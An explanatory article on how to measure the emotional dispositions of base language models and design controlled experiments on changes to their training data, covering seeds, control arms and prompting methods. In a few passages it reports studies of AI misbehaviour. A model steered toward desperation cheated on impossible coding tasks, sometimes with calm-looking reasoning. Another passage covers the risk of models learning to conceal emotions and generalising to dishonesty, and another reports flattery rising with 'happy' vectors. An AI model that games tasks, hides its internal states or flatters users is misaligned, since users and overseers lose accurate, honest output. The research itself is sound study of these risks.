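# Measuring the emotional dispositions of base language models before and after changes to their training data

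## Base models, emotional dispositions and changes to training data

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far. A base model is a language model that can continue a document but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Developers turn it into an assistant, such as Claude or ChatGPT, through a good deal of further training. Assistants often express enthusiasm, frustration or distress, and part of that tendency seems to come from the text used in the earliest and largest stage of training. Researchers have therefore proposed changing that text to make the finished assistant steadier under pressure. They need to know whether the change worked, preferably before the rest of training, which means measuring the base model.

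### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computation. Developers collect an enormous body of text, split it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust the model's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to each token that actually comes next. They do this by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t and includes no term for helpfulness or mood.

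Midtraining is a late phase of pretraining on a smaller, selected mix of data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and provisionally defines it as an intermediate phase, shorter than pretraining, that mixes general text with specialised material such as code, mathematics, and instructions with answers. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) also treats it as a separate stage, between training on general text and later assistant training. The instruction-style material matters for measurement because a "base" model may already have been trained on text close to assistant dialogue.

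Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate example conversations. Preference optimisation then shifts probability towards the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that score well on a test or rating. Fine-tuning can use far less data than the training before it. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. They fine-tuned the models on 2.15 million conversations, or about 4 billion tokens, which is under one per cent of the earlier total, and then used 270,000 preference pairs.

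*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses "base model" only for models with no training beyond pretraining, while Tice and colleagues also use it for models that have been midtrained. The wider usage is more practical here because many changes to training data are made during midtraining.

Given some text, a base model returns a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Marks and colleagues give the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a story about Linda, who wants a reference from her ex-colleague David and does not know that he is after the same job. The model continues with David's dilemma and the lukewarm reference he ends up giving. Doing this well requires keeping track of what both people want and what David is hiding. However, a base model may not answer a question put to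 it. It may continue a bare question with an answer, four more questions of the same type, or the rest of a forum thread. If the input looks like a dialogue with a helpful assistant, the most likely continuation is a helpful reply, so a base model can already serve as a rudimentary assistant.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

*EmoRSS* (2026), a study of how distressed wording affects refusals, provides evidence of how well the model GPT-4o recognises distress in text, but not of whether it tends to produce distressed text. The study pairs calm sentences with anxious ones, some of them restrained ("I form these sentences evenly, while anxiety presses inward"). A human rater and GPT-4o scored the sentences for perceived distress from 1 to 5, and the emotional versions scored 2.73 points higher than the calm ones.

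A model represents an emotion concept if it has an internal pattern of activation that corresponds to that concept. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) identified such patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 171 emotion words, using short stories about characters who felt each emotion. These patterns, called emotion vectors, become active for any character, whether the user, the assistant or someone in a novel. When a user cheerfully reports taking a dangerous dose of a painkiller, the "terrified" vector becomes more active even though nobody in the text has expressed terror.

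A model expresses emotion in its output text, which may not match its internal representation of emotion. When Sofroniew and colleagues artificially strengthened the "desperate" vector during coding tasks with impossible requirements, the model cheated more often, and in some transcripts its reasoning showed no visible sign of desperation. The reverse also happens harmlessly, as when a model writing a thriller portrays a panicking hostage because the plot calls for one.

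An emotional disposition is a specified speaker's stable tendency to produce certain emotional expressions or emotion-like behaviour across situations. One outburst or one active vector does not establish a disposition, since even a composed speaker may well be upset at a funeral. Establishing one requires a pattern of responses over many situations, including ones where most people would lose their temper. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) uses a similar definition of a persona, as whatever persists across one speaker's documents, so that persona and situation together predict behaviour.

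Under this definition, a tendency to reactivate the same emotional patterns in similar situations would be enough for a disposition, even if the model stores no lasting mood. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a stored mood and were doubtful that one exists. Their emotion vectors track whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words. A separate classifier for a speaker's lasting emotional state beat chance on test dialogues, but it also responded to natural documents with little discernible emotional content. The researchers leave open that such a state exists in a form their methods missed.

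Emotional dispositions are usually described on two axes. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is, and arousal is how activated or calm it is. *EmoRSS* defines distress as unpleasant and activated. Gloom is unpleasant with low arousal, and serenity is pleasant with low arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same axes roughly organise the emotion vectors of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across 45 emotions that people had also rated, the main direction of variation correlated with human valence ratings at 0.81 and the second with arousal ratings at 0.66. Measuring the axes separately guards against a common misreading, since a model whose outbursts have stopped may have become serene or gloomy, and a measure of intensity alone cannot distinguish the two. Two axes are still a coarse summary, because anger and fear sit close together on them but lead to quite different behaviour.

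### Why the speaker has to be stated

Unlike people, who have one point of view from birth, language models begin as text generators "without a privileged first-person perspective", as Sofroniew and colleagues put it, and only later take on the role of the assistant. So the question "how anxious is this base model?" has no answer unless it specifies which speaker the model is writing as.

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) gives a compact way to see the difficulty. Its training text comes from many speakers in particular states (emotions, beliefs, goals), and the data carry no label for those states. Call the speaker and state z, the context c and the next utterance u. The model's prediction is then in effect a weighted average:

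p(u | c) = Σ_z p(z | c) · p(u | c, z)

The emotional tone of a base model's output depends on how probable each sort of speaker is, given the context, and how each speaker would continue. A change to the training data can affect either factor. If a new model sounds calmer on average, its speakers may take bad news better, or the same prompt may produce fewer anxious speakers. Naming the speaker in the prompt removes much of this ambiguity, and a long backstory removes more.

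The frame is the text that determines who is speaking. Three frames are enough to show its effect on one model. The continuations below are illustrations, not recorded outputs.

| Frame | Opening | Possible continuation |
|---|---|---|
| An AI assistant | The AI assistant kept a work log. After the sixth failed test, it wrote that | the error had moved to a new line and it would check the input format next. |
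| A named character | After the sixth failed test, Marta shut the laptop and | cried, quietly, so that nobody in the office would hear. |
| No one in particular | After the sixth failed test, | the board grounded the aircraft and ordered a review of the fuel system. |

Averaging these into one score for composure would be a mistake. Marta's tears are good fiction, and a data change that removed them might have damaged the model's understanding of people without improving the assistant. The third continuation has no emotional speaker, so a low score there would mean very little.

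Tice and colleagues already take this approach to misaligned behaviour. They define a base model's "alignment prior" as the distribution of behaviours it draws from when conditioned to act as a particular persona. The variety of speakers remains in finished assistants. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) maps 275 character roles in the activations of three models, with the default assistant as one position among them. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that characters an assistant plays in the first person keep an internal core associated with the assistant, while characters it only writes about do not. "Play Marta" and "write about Marta" are therefore different frames, at least after post-training.

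Sofroniew and colleagues asked the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had not yet been post-trained, how it would feel about being withdrawn from service. In the assistant frame, it replied that it had no strong fear of being shut down and that Anthropic had created it to be helpful, harmless and honest. Presumably its training text contained descriptions or transcripts of earlier assistants, and the frame led it to imitate them. A calm score in the assistant frame may therefore reflect how older assistants spoke, and two models can be compared fairly only if their training data contained similar amounts of such text.

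### Ways of changing the training text

A data intervention is a deliberate change to training text. Most published experiments concern harmful or misaligned behaviour, so the versions of some methods that would apply to emotional dispositions are still hypothetical.

Filtering removes documents from the training data. A filter aimed at emotion might drop forum threads in which a speaker goes from one mistake to self-loathing. The closest large test is by Tice and colleagues, who used a blocklist to remove discussion of AI systems, about 9 per cent of the pretraining data, and replaced it with text drawn from the remainder. On questions with one aligned and one misaligned option, the base model's share of misaligned choices fell from 45 to 31 per cent.

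Upsampling adds more of a kind of text that the corpus already contains, such as memoirs of recovery after a setback or records of emergency crews who stay level-headed.

Rewriting keeps a document's content but changes its tone, for example by turning a furious complaint into a firm one. *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (2026) used a similar method, adding synthetic rewrites in several emotions during fine-tuning to make models robust to emotional wording. It measured task performance, which fell by 0.48 per cent on average with the rewrites alone. Task performance does not show whether the rewrites changed which emotions the models themselves tended to express. Tagging is a milder change than rewriting. It leaves a passage as it is but labels it, so that the model can learn an outburst together with a label identifying it as one.

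Synthetic documents are new texts written by another model. To shape emotional dispositions, they could be stories in which an AI system fails at a task, admits it and carries on without despair. In the study by Tice and colleagues, adding documents about AI systems choosing well, at roughly 1 per cent of the training tokens, reduced misaligned choices from 45 to 9 per cent, while adding documents about AI systems choosing badly raised them to 51 per cent. Adding good examples reduced misaligned choices far more than removing bad ones did. One explanation they offer is that the filtered training data contained hardly any examples of an AI in a high-stakes situation. The same could be true of emotion, since a model needs examples of adversity to learn a resilient response to it, but this is an inference from a related trait.

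Minder and colleagues inserted short first-person reflections, averaging 53 tokens, into about a tenth of the pretraining documents, so that one consistent voice with stated values repeatedly commented on the rest of the corpus. Researchers could use the same method with emotional reactions in place of moral ones. Minder and colleagues' results differ from those of Tice and colleagues on when to intervene. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit from midtraining alone, whereas Minder and colleagues found that starting at the first token led to better choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, by about 4 points for their smaller model and 19 for the larger. The two teams changed different text and asked different questions, so neither result shows when an emotional intervention should begin.

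*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to affect. Its stories showed one person helping another with spreadsheets or a personal crisis. In one version, the helper's body language, such as fingers pausing over the keys, suggested a dislike of spreadsheets, but the helper never mentioned it and kept giving good advice. After fine-tuning on 4,000 such stories, the assistant Kimi-K2.6 chose spreadsheet tasks less often. The study also found that traits transfer more readily from characters who resemble the persona being tested. This held for base models that were fine-tuned on stories and then given a persona through a few examples in the prompt. An intervention can therefore have a large effect under one persona and almost none under another.

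### Anthropic's proposal to start in pretraining

In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic suggested shaping a model's emotional foundations during pretraining by curating the data to emphasise healthy emotional regulation, resilience in adversity and balanced expression. They also suggested attaching some of the examples to AI characters, perhaps to Claude by name, to give the examples more influence on the assistant. Anthropic's plain-language account of the work, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), adds "composed empathy" and warmth that keeps appropriate boundaries to the qualities the data should emphasise.

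The emotion vectors look largely the same before and after post-training, which suggests that the model inherits them from human writing, including dysfunctional writing. They also affect the model's behaviour. In the impossible coding tasks, the model cheated about 5 per cent of the time when the "desperate" vector was strongly suppressed and about 70 per cent of the time when it was strongly amplified.

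Sofroniew and colleagues fear that penalising displays of negative emotion later in training would remove the displays but leave the underlying representations, teaching the model to conceal them. They also fear that this habit could spread to other kinds of dishonesty. The desperate but composed transcripts illustrate the problem, since the vector can drive behaviour without any trace of emotion in the text. Sofroniew and colleagues add that a model without any negative reactions might fail to respond properly to something alarming. Marks and colleagues similarly argue that training an assistant to deny having emotions may teach the model that the assistant is the sort of character who hides them.

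Sofroniew and colleagues aim for the emotional profile of a trusted adviser, who can disagree kindly, rather than for more cheerfulness. Strengthening the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vectors made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to flatter users, and weakening them made it harsher.

This remains a proposal, because the study did not retrain a model on curated text, and Sofroniew and colleagues say they are highly uncertain about best practice. Changing the pretraining data also would not automatically avoid the concealment problem. If characters in the curated stories speak calmly while the narration describes their clenched hands, the spreadsheet result suggests that a model may learn the tension they are hiding. A test of the proposal therefore has to examine the model's internal representations as well as its wording.

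### Four kinds of instrument

Questionnaires score a model's traits or states by summing its answers to standard statements about feelings or habits. Emotional-intelligence tests use an answer key to score the model's judgments of what a person is likely to feel or how best to handle a feeling. Probes of internal activations measure how strongly emotion vectors activate while the model processes a chosen text. Behavioural tests present a situation in which a speaker faces failure, rejection or threat, and score what the model writes next. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) uses this method to measure distress in base models and finished assistants.

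Emotional-intelligence tests mostly measure recognition of emotions, and probes measure how emotions are represented inside the model. Questionnaires measure emotional expression through self-description, while stress tests measure it through behavior. Any claim about a disposition requires such measurements across many situations with the same speaker.

None of the four gives direct evidence about subjective experience. Sofroniew and colleagues say explicitly that their findings do not imply it, and *Many Are My Names* includes the same caveat about its personas. A system could produce all of these readings if it had learned from human accounts of fear how frightened people talk and act, whether or not it felt anything.

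## Comparing models trained on different data

To measure how much stories about composure in the training data changed a model, a developer needs to compare it with a second model trained the same way but without the stories. Otherwise, a model that scores 3.8 out of 5 for composure might have scored 3.8 without them, and the developer would not know.

Let S(D, s) be the disposition score of a model trained on data D with seed s. The seed is the random starting point of a training run, which determines the model's initial parameters and usually the order of its documents. If D₁ is the changed data and D₀ the original, the effect of the change is

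Δ = E_s[S(D₁, s)] − E_s[S(D₀, s)]

where E_s is the average over all the seeds a developer might have used. The architecture, training recipe, speaker, questions and scoring stay the same on both sides.

The formula averages over seeds because developers want to predict what the data will do in their next training run, which will have a different seed. Someone who only has to choose between two finished models can compare their scores directly. This shows which model is calmer, but not whether the data made it calmer.

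### Why released models cannot give the answer

Comparing base models that two companies have already released would cost almost nothing, but such models also differ in size, tokeniser, length of training and midtraining mix, any of which could affect the score.

In *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious*, Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij (2021) provide some evidence of how large the other influences can be. They studied the emotions that older language models, which fill in a hidden word, associate with social groups. They gave each model prompts such as "Why are comedians so …?" in five phrasings, collected the 200 most probable words for each, and looked the words up in a lexicon that labels about 14,000 English words with eight emotions and two sentiments. A group's emotion profile is the share of its words that carry each label. To compare two models, they checked whether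 the same groups had similar profiles in both, which allows for one model producing more negative words overall.

The best-matched pair, the smaller versions of RoBERTa and BART, had the same training data but different architectures and training tasks, and their profiles correlated at only 0.44. Small and large versions of the same model, trained on the same data and task, showed little or no correlation. These are old models, and some of the disagreement may be noise from seeds or from the lexicon. But if models with identical data can differ this much, a difference between two companies' models is very weak evidence about their data.

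### Building the arms

The alternative is to train models for the experiment. Each data mix is one arm of the experiment, and all arms use the same architecture, tokeniser, number of training tokens, batch size and learning-rate schedule (the plan for how large the parameter updates are at each step).

Suppose the original corpus has 500 billion tokens and the intervention adds 5 billion tokens of machine-written stories in which people and AI systems handle setbacks calmly. The new corpus contains more composure, but also more fiction and more machine-written prose, and it is one per cent longer. To separate the effects of these changes, researchers can train a control model on the original corpus plus 5 billion tokens of unrelated stories of similar length from the same generator, perhaps about people cataloguing libraries and repairing boats. The difference in scores between the model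 trained on calm stories and the control model estimates the effect of the stories' content. The difference between the control model and the original model shows the effect of adding synthetic fiction alone.

The unrelated stories contain few setbacks, however, so a difference could come from training on stories about adversity, whether or not the characters stay calm. Another arm, in which characters meet the same setbacks but lose their composure, would help test this because it matches the composed arm in topic as well as length.

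Filtering needs a different control. If a filter removes 9 per cent of documents and the developer replaces them by repeating others, the filtered model is trained on more repeated text as well as less of the targeted text. To control for the repetition, the developer can train a second model on data with a random 9 per cent of documents removed and replaced in the same way.

Before training, researchers should run an emotion classifier on samples of each training mix to confirm that the mixes differ as intended. *Emotion is Not Just a Label* found that 10 million documents from a large web corpus were mostly neutral or happy, with a long tail of emotionally charged material. A filter aimed at distress would mainly remove text from that tail, and might also remove a disproportionate share of personal writing, such as posts about illness or divorce. A different classifier should later score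 the models, because otherwise the same mistakes would affect both the intervention and the result.

The comparison is more informative with several doses, such as arms that receive 0.1, 0.3 and 1 per cent composed stories, with unrelated stories added to keep the total constant. A score that rises steadily with the dose is less likely to be an accident than a single difference between two arms. The rise may not be steady, though. When Choenni and colleagues trained models further on 10, 25, 50 or 100 per cent of a set of news articles, using fewer articles did not always produce a smaller change in the emotion profiles.

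### The "Alignment Pretraining" models

The most complete public example of such an experiment concerns AI behaviour rather than emotion. Tice and colleagues compared eleven base models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied whether they kept AI-related text in the corpus and when in training they introduced synthetic documents about AI systems.

| When the synthetic text entered | Synthetic tokens per model | Models |
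|---|---|---|
| Never | None | Unfiltered; filtered |
| Throughout pretraining and midtraining | About 5.5 billion | Unfiltered with aligned text; filtered with aligned text; unfiltered with misaligned text |
| Midtraining only | About 0.5 billion | The same three combinations |
| Continued pretraining, after midtraining | About 0.5 billion, plus 0.5 billion repeated from midtraining | The same three combinations |

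The researchers started from 2,671 test questions. For each one, they had other models write roughly 2,800 documents in which an AI system chooses well (the aligned text) and about as many in which it chooses badly (the misaligned text), in forms ranging from news articles to plot summaries. They wrote no documents for another 1,503 questions, drawn from a textbook, so they could test whether the effects extended beyond the scenarios in the training text. An experiment on emotion also needs test situations that don't appear in the training stories, because otherwise a model may answer calmly only because it was trained on a story about the same situation.

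Their filter removed any document that named a major AI company or used a term such as "large language model", as well as documents that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills". This excluded neutral articles about machine learning along with stories about robots that kill, so the results cannot separate the effect of the tone of AI coverage from that of its quantity.

None of the eleven models received extra tokens on an unrelated subject. The models with synthetic text throughout training saw about one per cent more tokens than the unfiltered baseline, and all the extra tokens were machine-written. Comparing the aligned and misaligned models partly controls for this, because they received equal amounts of similar synthetic text. A difference between those two models is good evidence that content matters, but it does not show how far either would have moved from the baseline with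 5.5 billion tokens on an unrelated subject.

The continued-pretraining models also lack a matched control. They trained on a further billion tokens with a fresh learning-rate cycle, but no comparison model trained on a billion tokens of repeated midtraining text alone. Some of their change may therefore come from the extra training rather than the new data.

Comparing models by when synthetic text was added is also difficult because the models that received it throughout got about eleven times as much as the others. Tice and colleagues held the share of synthetic text near 1 per cent in both pretraining and midtraining, so the set does not include a series of models given different amounts at the same stage.

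Each arm also has only one seed. For the unfiltered baseline, Tice and colleagues reused a pretraining checkpoint from an earlier project, Deep Ignorance, and the models with synthetic text throughout training saw their documents in a different order. The baseline also had the strongest tendency to favour an answer because of its position in the list. The researchers averaged over both answer orders, which removes most of the direct effect on the scores, but the baseline may still differ from the other models in ways that have nothing to do with AI-related text. The midtraining-only models on unfiltered data are better matched to the baseline because they start from the same pretraining checkpoint.

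The published error bars cover eight formats of each question (four wordings, each in two answer orders). They show how sensitive a finished model is to formatting, but not how much results would vary between models trained with different seeds. Chance variation between seeds is an unlikely explanation for the 36-point fall in misaligned choices with aligned text, but it could plausibly account for the 6-point rise with misaligned text. After post-training, average scores on seven ability tests were 2 to 4 points lower with aligned text than for the unfiltered baseline. This difference might also be due to chance, since Tice and colleagues say they could not afford to measure how much such scores vary between seeds. A real drop in ability could distort emotional measures, because a weaker model may sound calm only because it missed the point of a distressing story.

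A full run, including post-training, took about 20,000 GPU hours and cost around $35,000. Four arms with five seeds each would cost about $700,000 at that size.

### How much seeds matter

The best public data on random seeds come from small models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The ten runs at each size used the same hyperparameters and the same corpus of 300 billion tokens. The seed changed the initial parameters and how the software packed documents into batches.

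Average performance was mostly stable across seeds. Two of the fifty runs were outliers, both at the largest size, in which accuracy dropped and the training loss spiked. Internal representations were also similar, judging by classifiers that predict seven kinds of linguistic information from the activations. One of the seven was sentiment, which is mildly encouraging for work on emotion.

Individual answers were less stable. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa,

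κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of questions on which two models agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa settled at about 0.5. If each question has four options that the models choose equally often, chance agreement is 25 per cent, and a kappa of 0.5 means that two seeds give the same answer to 62.5 per cent of questions. Two models can thus have the same accuracy while getting different questions right.

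*PolyPythias* found that measures of gender bias varied widely between seeds, which it attributes to small or badly written tests rather than real differences in bias. Disposition scores resemble bias scores more than accuracy scores, because disposition and bias tests both measure which response a model favours when no answer is simply correct. Tice and colleagues cite *PolyPythias* as a reason to expect stable training, which seems reasonable for accuracy. But it is weak evidence that a composure score would be stable, especially in a model seventeen times larger than any in *PolyPythias*. Van der Wal and colleagues report that another group had trained ten 7-billion-parameter models with different seeds but had not released them.

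An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose composed stories truly raise a composure score by 0.15 on a five-point scale. Scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the measurement of each model has a standard error of 0.03 because the test uses a limited number of questions. With n seeds per arm, the standard error of the difference between the two arms is

SE = √[2 × (0.10² + 0.03²) / n]

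| Seeds per arm | Standard error | Standard error with perfect measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

With one seed per arm, the noise is as large as the effect, and an experiment could easily find that the stories made the model less composed. Perfect measurement would only reduce the standard error from 0.15 to 0.14. With five seeds per arm, the researchers would have to estimate the seed variation from just ten models, and a conventional t-test at the 5 per cent level would detect the effect only about half the time. Ten seeds per arm would raise that to roughly 85 per cent.

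Researchers who cannot pay for this have two reasonable options. They can train small models with many seeds and a large one with a few, provided the small models can do the task. Or they can branch several midtraining runs from one pretraining checkpoint. In Tice and colleagues' recipe, midtraining takes about a tenth of the tokens, so five branches use roughly half as many tokens as one full run. Because the branches all inherit the quirks of that checkpoint, they will probably understate the variation between complete runs.

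Using the same seeds in both arms and comparing the models in pairs may also help. If a seed produces an unusually calm model in both arms, subtracting one score from the other removes that shared effect. The gain may be small, because adding documents changes how the software packs every later batch, so the two runs soon train on different sequences.

### Many answers from one prompt

Because software picks each token partly at random, researchers often sample many continuations of one prompt. Continuations of the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so twenty of them carry less information than single continuations of twenty different prompts. Survey statisticians, who face the same problem when they interview several people in one household, correct for it with the design effect:

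design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of answers per prompt and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would give the same precision.

If a study samples 20 answers to each of 100 prompts, and answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 2,000 answers are equivalent to about 300 independent ones. Sampling 100 answers per prompt would produce 10,000 answers, equivalent to about 326 independent ones. With only 100 prompts, the equivalent number cannot exceed about 333, however many answers the study samples. Spreading the original 2,000 answers over 400 prompts, with five answers each, would raise it to about 909.

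Reaching the measurement error of 0.03 in the earlier example therefore takes about 1,100 independent answers if single answers have a standard deviation of one point. Using 500 prompts with five answers each would supply that many. Fewer may be enough if both arms answer the same prompts and the analysis subtracts scores prompt by prompt, because some situations are upsetting for any speaker and the subtraction removes that shared effect. Neither more answers nor matched prompts reduce the variation between seeds, so an analysis that treats 2,500 answers from one model as 2,500 independent tests of the training data will greatly overstate the certainty of its result.

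### When to measure, and what to decide beforehand

Testing a model at several checkpoints shows whether a difference lasts. Tice and colleagues tested their models every 2,000 steps of midtraining, or about every 8.4 billion tokens. Most models reached their final rate of misaligned choices fairly early. The model that had received misaligned text throughout pretraining became much less misaligned during the first 2,000 steps, even though the proportion of misaligned documents stayed the same, and the researchers could not explain why. Someone who tested that model only before midtraining would have judged the text's effect quite differently from someone who tested it only afterward.

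Very early checkpoints can also mislead, because two arms could look identical when neither model can follow the story yet. In *PolyPythias*, agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, when the models were only beginning to give non-random answers, and then fell. The researchers suspect that the models had all started with the same wrong default.

Measuring three speakers with four instruments at five checkpoints gives 60 comparisons. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about three would appear significant even if the change in training data had no effect. Researchers should therefore write down one main comparison before seeing any scores, such as the composed arm's score minus the control arm's in the assistant frame, at the final checkpoint, on situations absent from the training stories. The other comparisons can still suggest ideas for later experiments.

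The plan also needs a rule for excluding failed runs, since training went wrong for two of the ten largest *PolyPythias* models. A spike in the training loss is a sensible reason to exclude a run, because researchers can spot it without looking at the disposition score. Dropping a run because its composure score seems odd would remove the variation that multiple seeds are used to measure. The rule must apply to every arm, and the report should state how many runs each arm lost, in case the intervention makes training unstable.

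### Experiments with emotional text

Choenni and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in the other half of their 2021 study. After measuring the emotion profiles of social groups in five models, they trained each model further on 4,354 articles from one of five American or British news sources (the *New Yorker*, the *Guardian*, Reuters, Fox News or Breitbart) and measured the profiles again. They call this fine-tuning, but the models were still trained to fill in hidden words, using ordinary articles, so it is closer to continued pretraining than to assistant training.

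The profiles changed in every model and with every source, and some associations had already shifted after about 1,000 articles. Training RoBERTa on Reuters produced weaker emotional associations than training it on the other sources shown. The *Guardian* produced stronger negative associations than Fox News towards some groups, including academics and conservatives. The model associated anger with similar groups after training on either of these two sources, but the anger came with fear more often after Fox News and with disgust more often after the *Guardian*. The words it associated with the police differed sharply between sources, and included "cold" and "inept" after the *New Yorker* and "polite" and "loyal" after Fox News.

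Using the same number of articles from each source was a good choice because the sources can serve as controls for one another, though token counts may still differ because articles vary in length. No model was further trained on unrelated text, so differences from the original model include any effects of further training itself. The error bars on the dose results show variation between categories of social group, not between training runs, so the uneven response to dose is hard to interpret without repeating the training with different seeds.

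More importantly, these profiles describe attitudes towards other people, and a model that associates the police with fear does not necessarily write fearful speakers. The study is good evidence that a modest amount of ordinary text can change a model's emotional associations, but much weaker evidence about how a speaker in the model's text would react to bad news.

A limited search found no published experiment that varied the emotional content of pretraining text and then measured the resulting model's emotional dispositions. The closest pretraining study, by Tice and colleagues, varied text about AI decisions and found little difference in neuroticism, one of the traits in its personality tests. The size of the effect that emotional curation would have is therefore unknown, as is how much any emotional score varies between training seeds. A small pilot that trains models on the unchanged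 corpus with several seeds would at least estimate that variation, which researchers need to know before deciding how many models to train.

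## Eliciting answers from a model that only continues text

If a researcher types "How calm are you when a plan falls apart? Answer from 1 to 5", an assistant would choose a number, but a base model may treat the line as part of a magazine survey and continue with a reader's reply. Any number in that reply describes the reader. A stricter instruction may not help, because surveys also contain strict instructions. An assistant's chat format can also fail, because the markers that open each turn may never have appeared in the base model's training text.

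The researcher therefore has to write the start of a document that would most naturally continue with a scorable answer from the right speaker. There are four common ways to do this, and many experiments combine them.

### Reading the probabilities of the answer options

The researcher gives the model a multiple-choice question that stops just before the answer, for example at "Answer: (". The researcher then looks up the probability of each option letter as the next token, without having the model generate any text. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) used this method in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* to put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models.

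If option k is worth vₖ points and its letter has probability pₖ, the expected score for the item is

score = (Σₖ vₖ pₖ) / M, where M = Σₖ pₖ

M is the valid mass, the total probability of the options. Dividing each option's probability by M makes the probabilities add up to one. Here is an invented result for the item "I stay calm when my work goes wrong", with an AI assistant as the named speaker.

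| Next token | Points | Probability | Share of valid mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (strongly disagree) | 1 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| B (disagree) | 2 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| C (neither) | 3 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| D (agree) | 4 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| E (strongly agree) | 5 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Anything else | – | 0.40 | – |

The valid mass is 0.60 and the expected score is 1.98 / 0.60 = 3.30. The other 40 per cent of the probability went to tokens that are not answer options, such as a line break or the start of a comment. The score would have been 2.38 if all of that probability had gone to "strongly disagree", and 3.98 if it had gone to "strongly agree". Each score should therefore be reported with its valid mass, because a score based on only 5 per cent of the model's probability reflects very little of its output.

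Some of the missing probability mass may be on the same answer letters, tokenised differently. Many tokenisers treat "D" and "D" with a space before it as different tokens, so Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) add the two probabilities together in *RBCorr*.

A simpler rule, which Tice and colleagues used for their personality tests, takes the most probable letter as the answer, but this discards information. If a change in training data moved the shares in the table to 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.15, the expected score would fall to 3.20, but the most probable answer would still be D.

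The method's worst failure is easy to mistake for a sensible result. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over different orders of the options, the base models' answers were close to uniform, whatever the question. On a five-point item, a uniform distribution has a mean score of exactly 3, so a model whose answers don't depend on the item's content gets the same score as a moderately calm speaker. Those models are now old, but it is still worth including a few items with obvious answers, such as "I have walked on the sun", to check for this failure.

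The options can also be whole sentences. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) gives the model a realistic situation and compares the log-probabilities of candidate responses that express different traits. For composure, the candidates might be "She reread the error log" and "She swore at the error log". This suits a base model well because it doesn't require answer letters or rating scales. Long sentences have lower probabilities because they contain more tokens, so researchers usually divide the log-probability by length. Common phrases also get higher probabilities than rare ones, so it helps to keep the candidates as alike as possible.

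### Giving solved examples first

A researcher can give the model several questions with their answers, followed by a new question in the same layout. The model continues the pattern with an answer in the expected form, which the researcher can read as a probability or as text. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found base models unstable when asked directly, so they gave them three solved examples. They prepared versions with and without formatting marks, a sensible precaution because a model may copy the style of its examples as well as their layout.

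The examples can also influence the model's answer. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), a sentence naming one option just before the model had to answer had measurable effects inside both a base model and its instruction-tuned counterpart. Emotional examples are particularly risky. If the speaker in the first solved item strongly agrees that "I worry about everything", the model's next answer will probably also fit an anxious speaker. Neutral examples such as "I own a bicycle", with answers spread evenly over the scale, avoid most of the problem.

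For the same reason, a long questionnaire should not run as one continuous document, where each answer becomes an example for the next. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) collected ratings of emotional situations on 17 dimensions and asked for each rating separately so that the order of the dimensions could not affect the answers.

Solved examples in the prompt do not remove a model's preference for particular answers. Bhatt and Ivanova gave the base version of Llama 3.1 8B an instruction and two solved examples, then asked it simple yes-or-no questions about short texts. It got 59 per cent right. When they corrected for its general preference for one of the two words, accuracy rose to 88 per cent, within one percentage point of the instruction-tuned version after the same correction. The base model evidently had the information it needed to answer, but its preference for one word had hidden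 this.

### Prefilling a reply

A prefill is the opening of a reply, which the experimenter supplies and the model continues. The input might be a description of six failed tests followed by "The assistant wrote: 'I have looked at the results again and", and the model would then produce the rest of the sentence and whatever follows. The prefill establishes who is speaking and that a reply has begun, both of which a bare question leaves open. A very short prefill can also set the format of the answer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* used "The answer is (" to get a letter from a base model.

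Prefills also let researchers give a base model and a finished assistant the same opening, as *Gemma Needs Help* does when it compares their distress. The two models may still process the same words differently. In the sycophancy experiment, the strongest early attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) had more than twice the effect in the instruction-tuned model as in the base model, while heads late in the network had almost the same effects in both.

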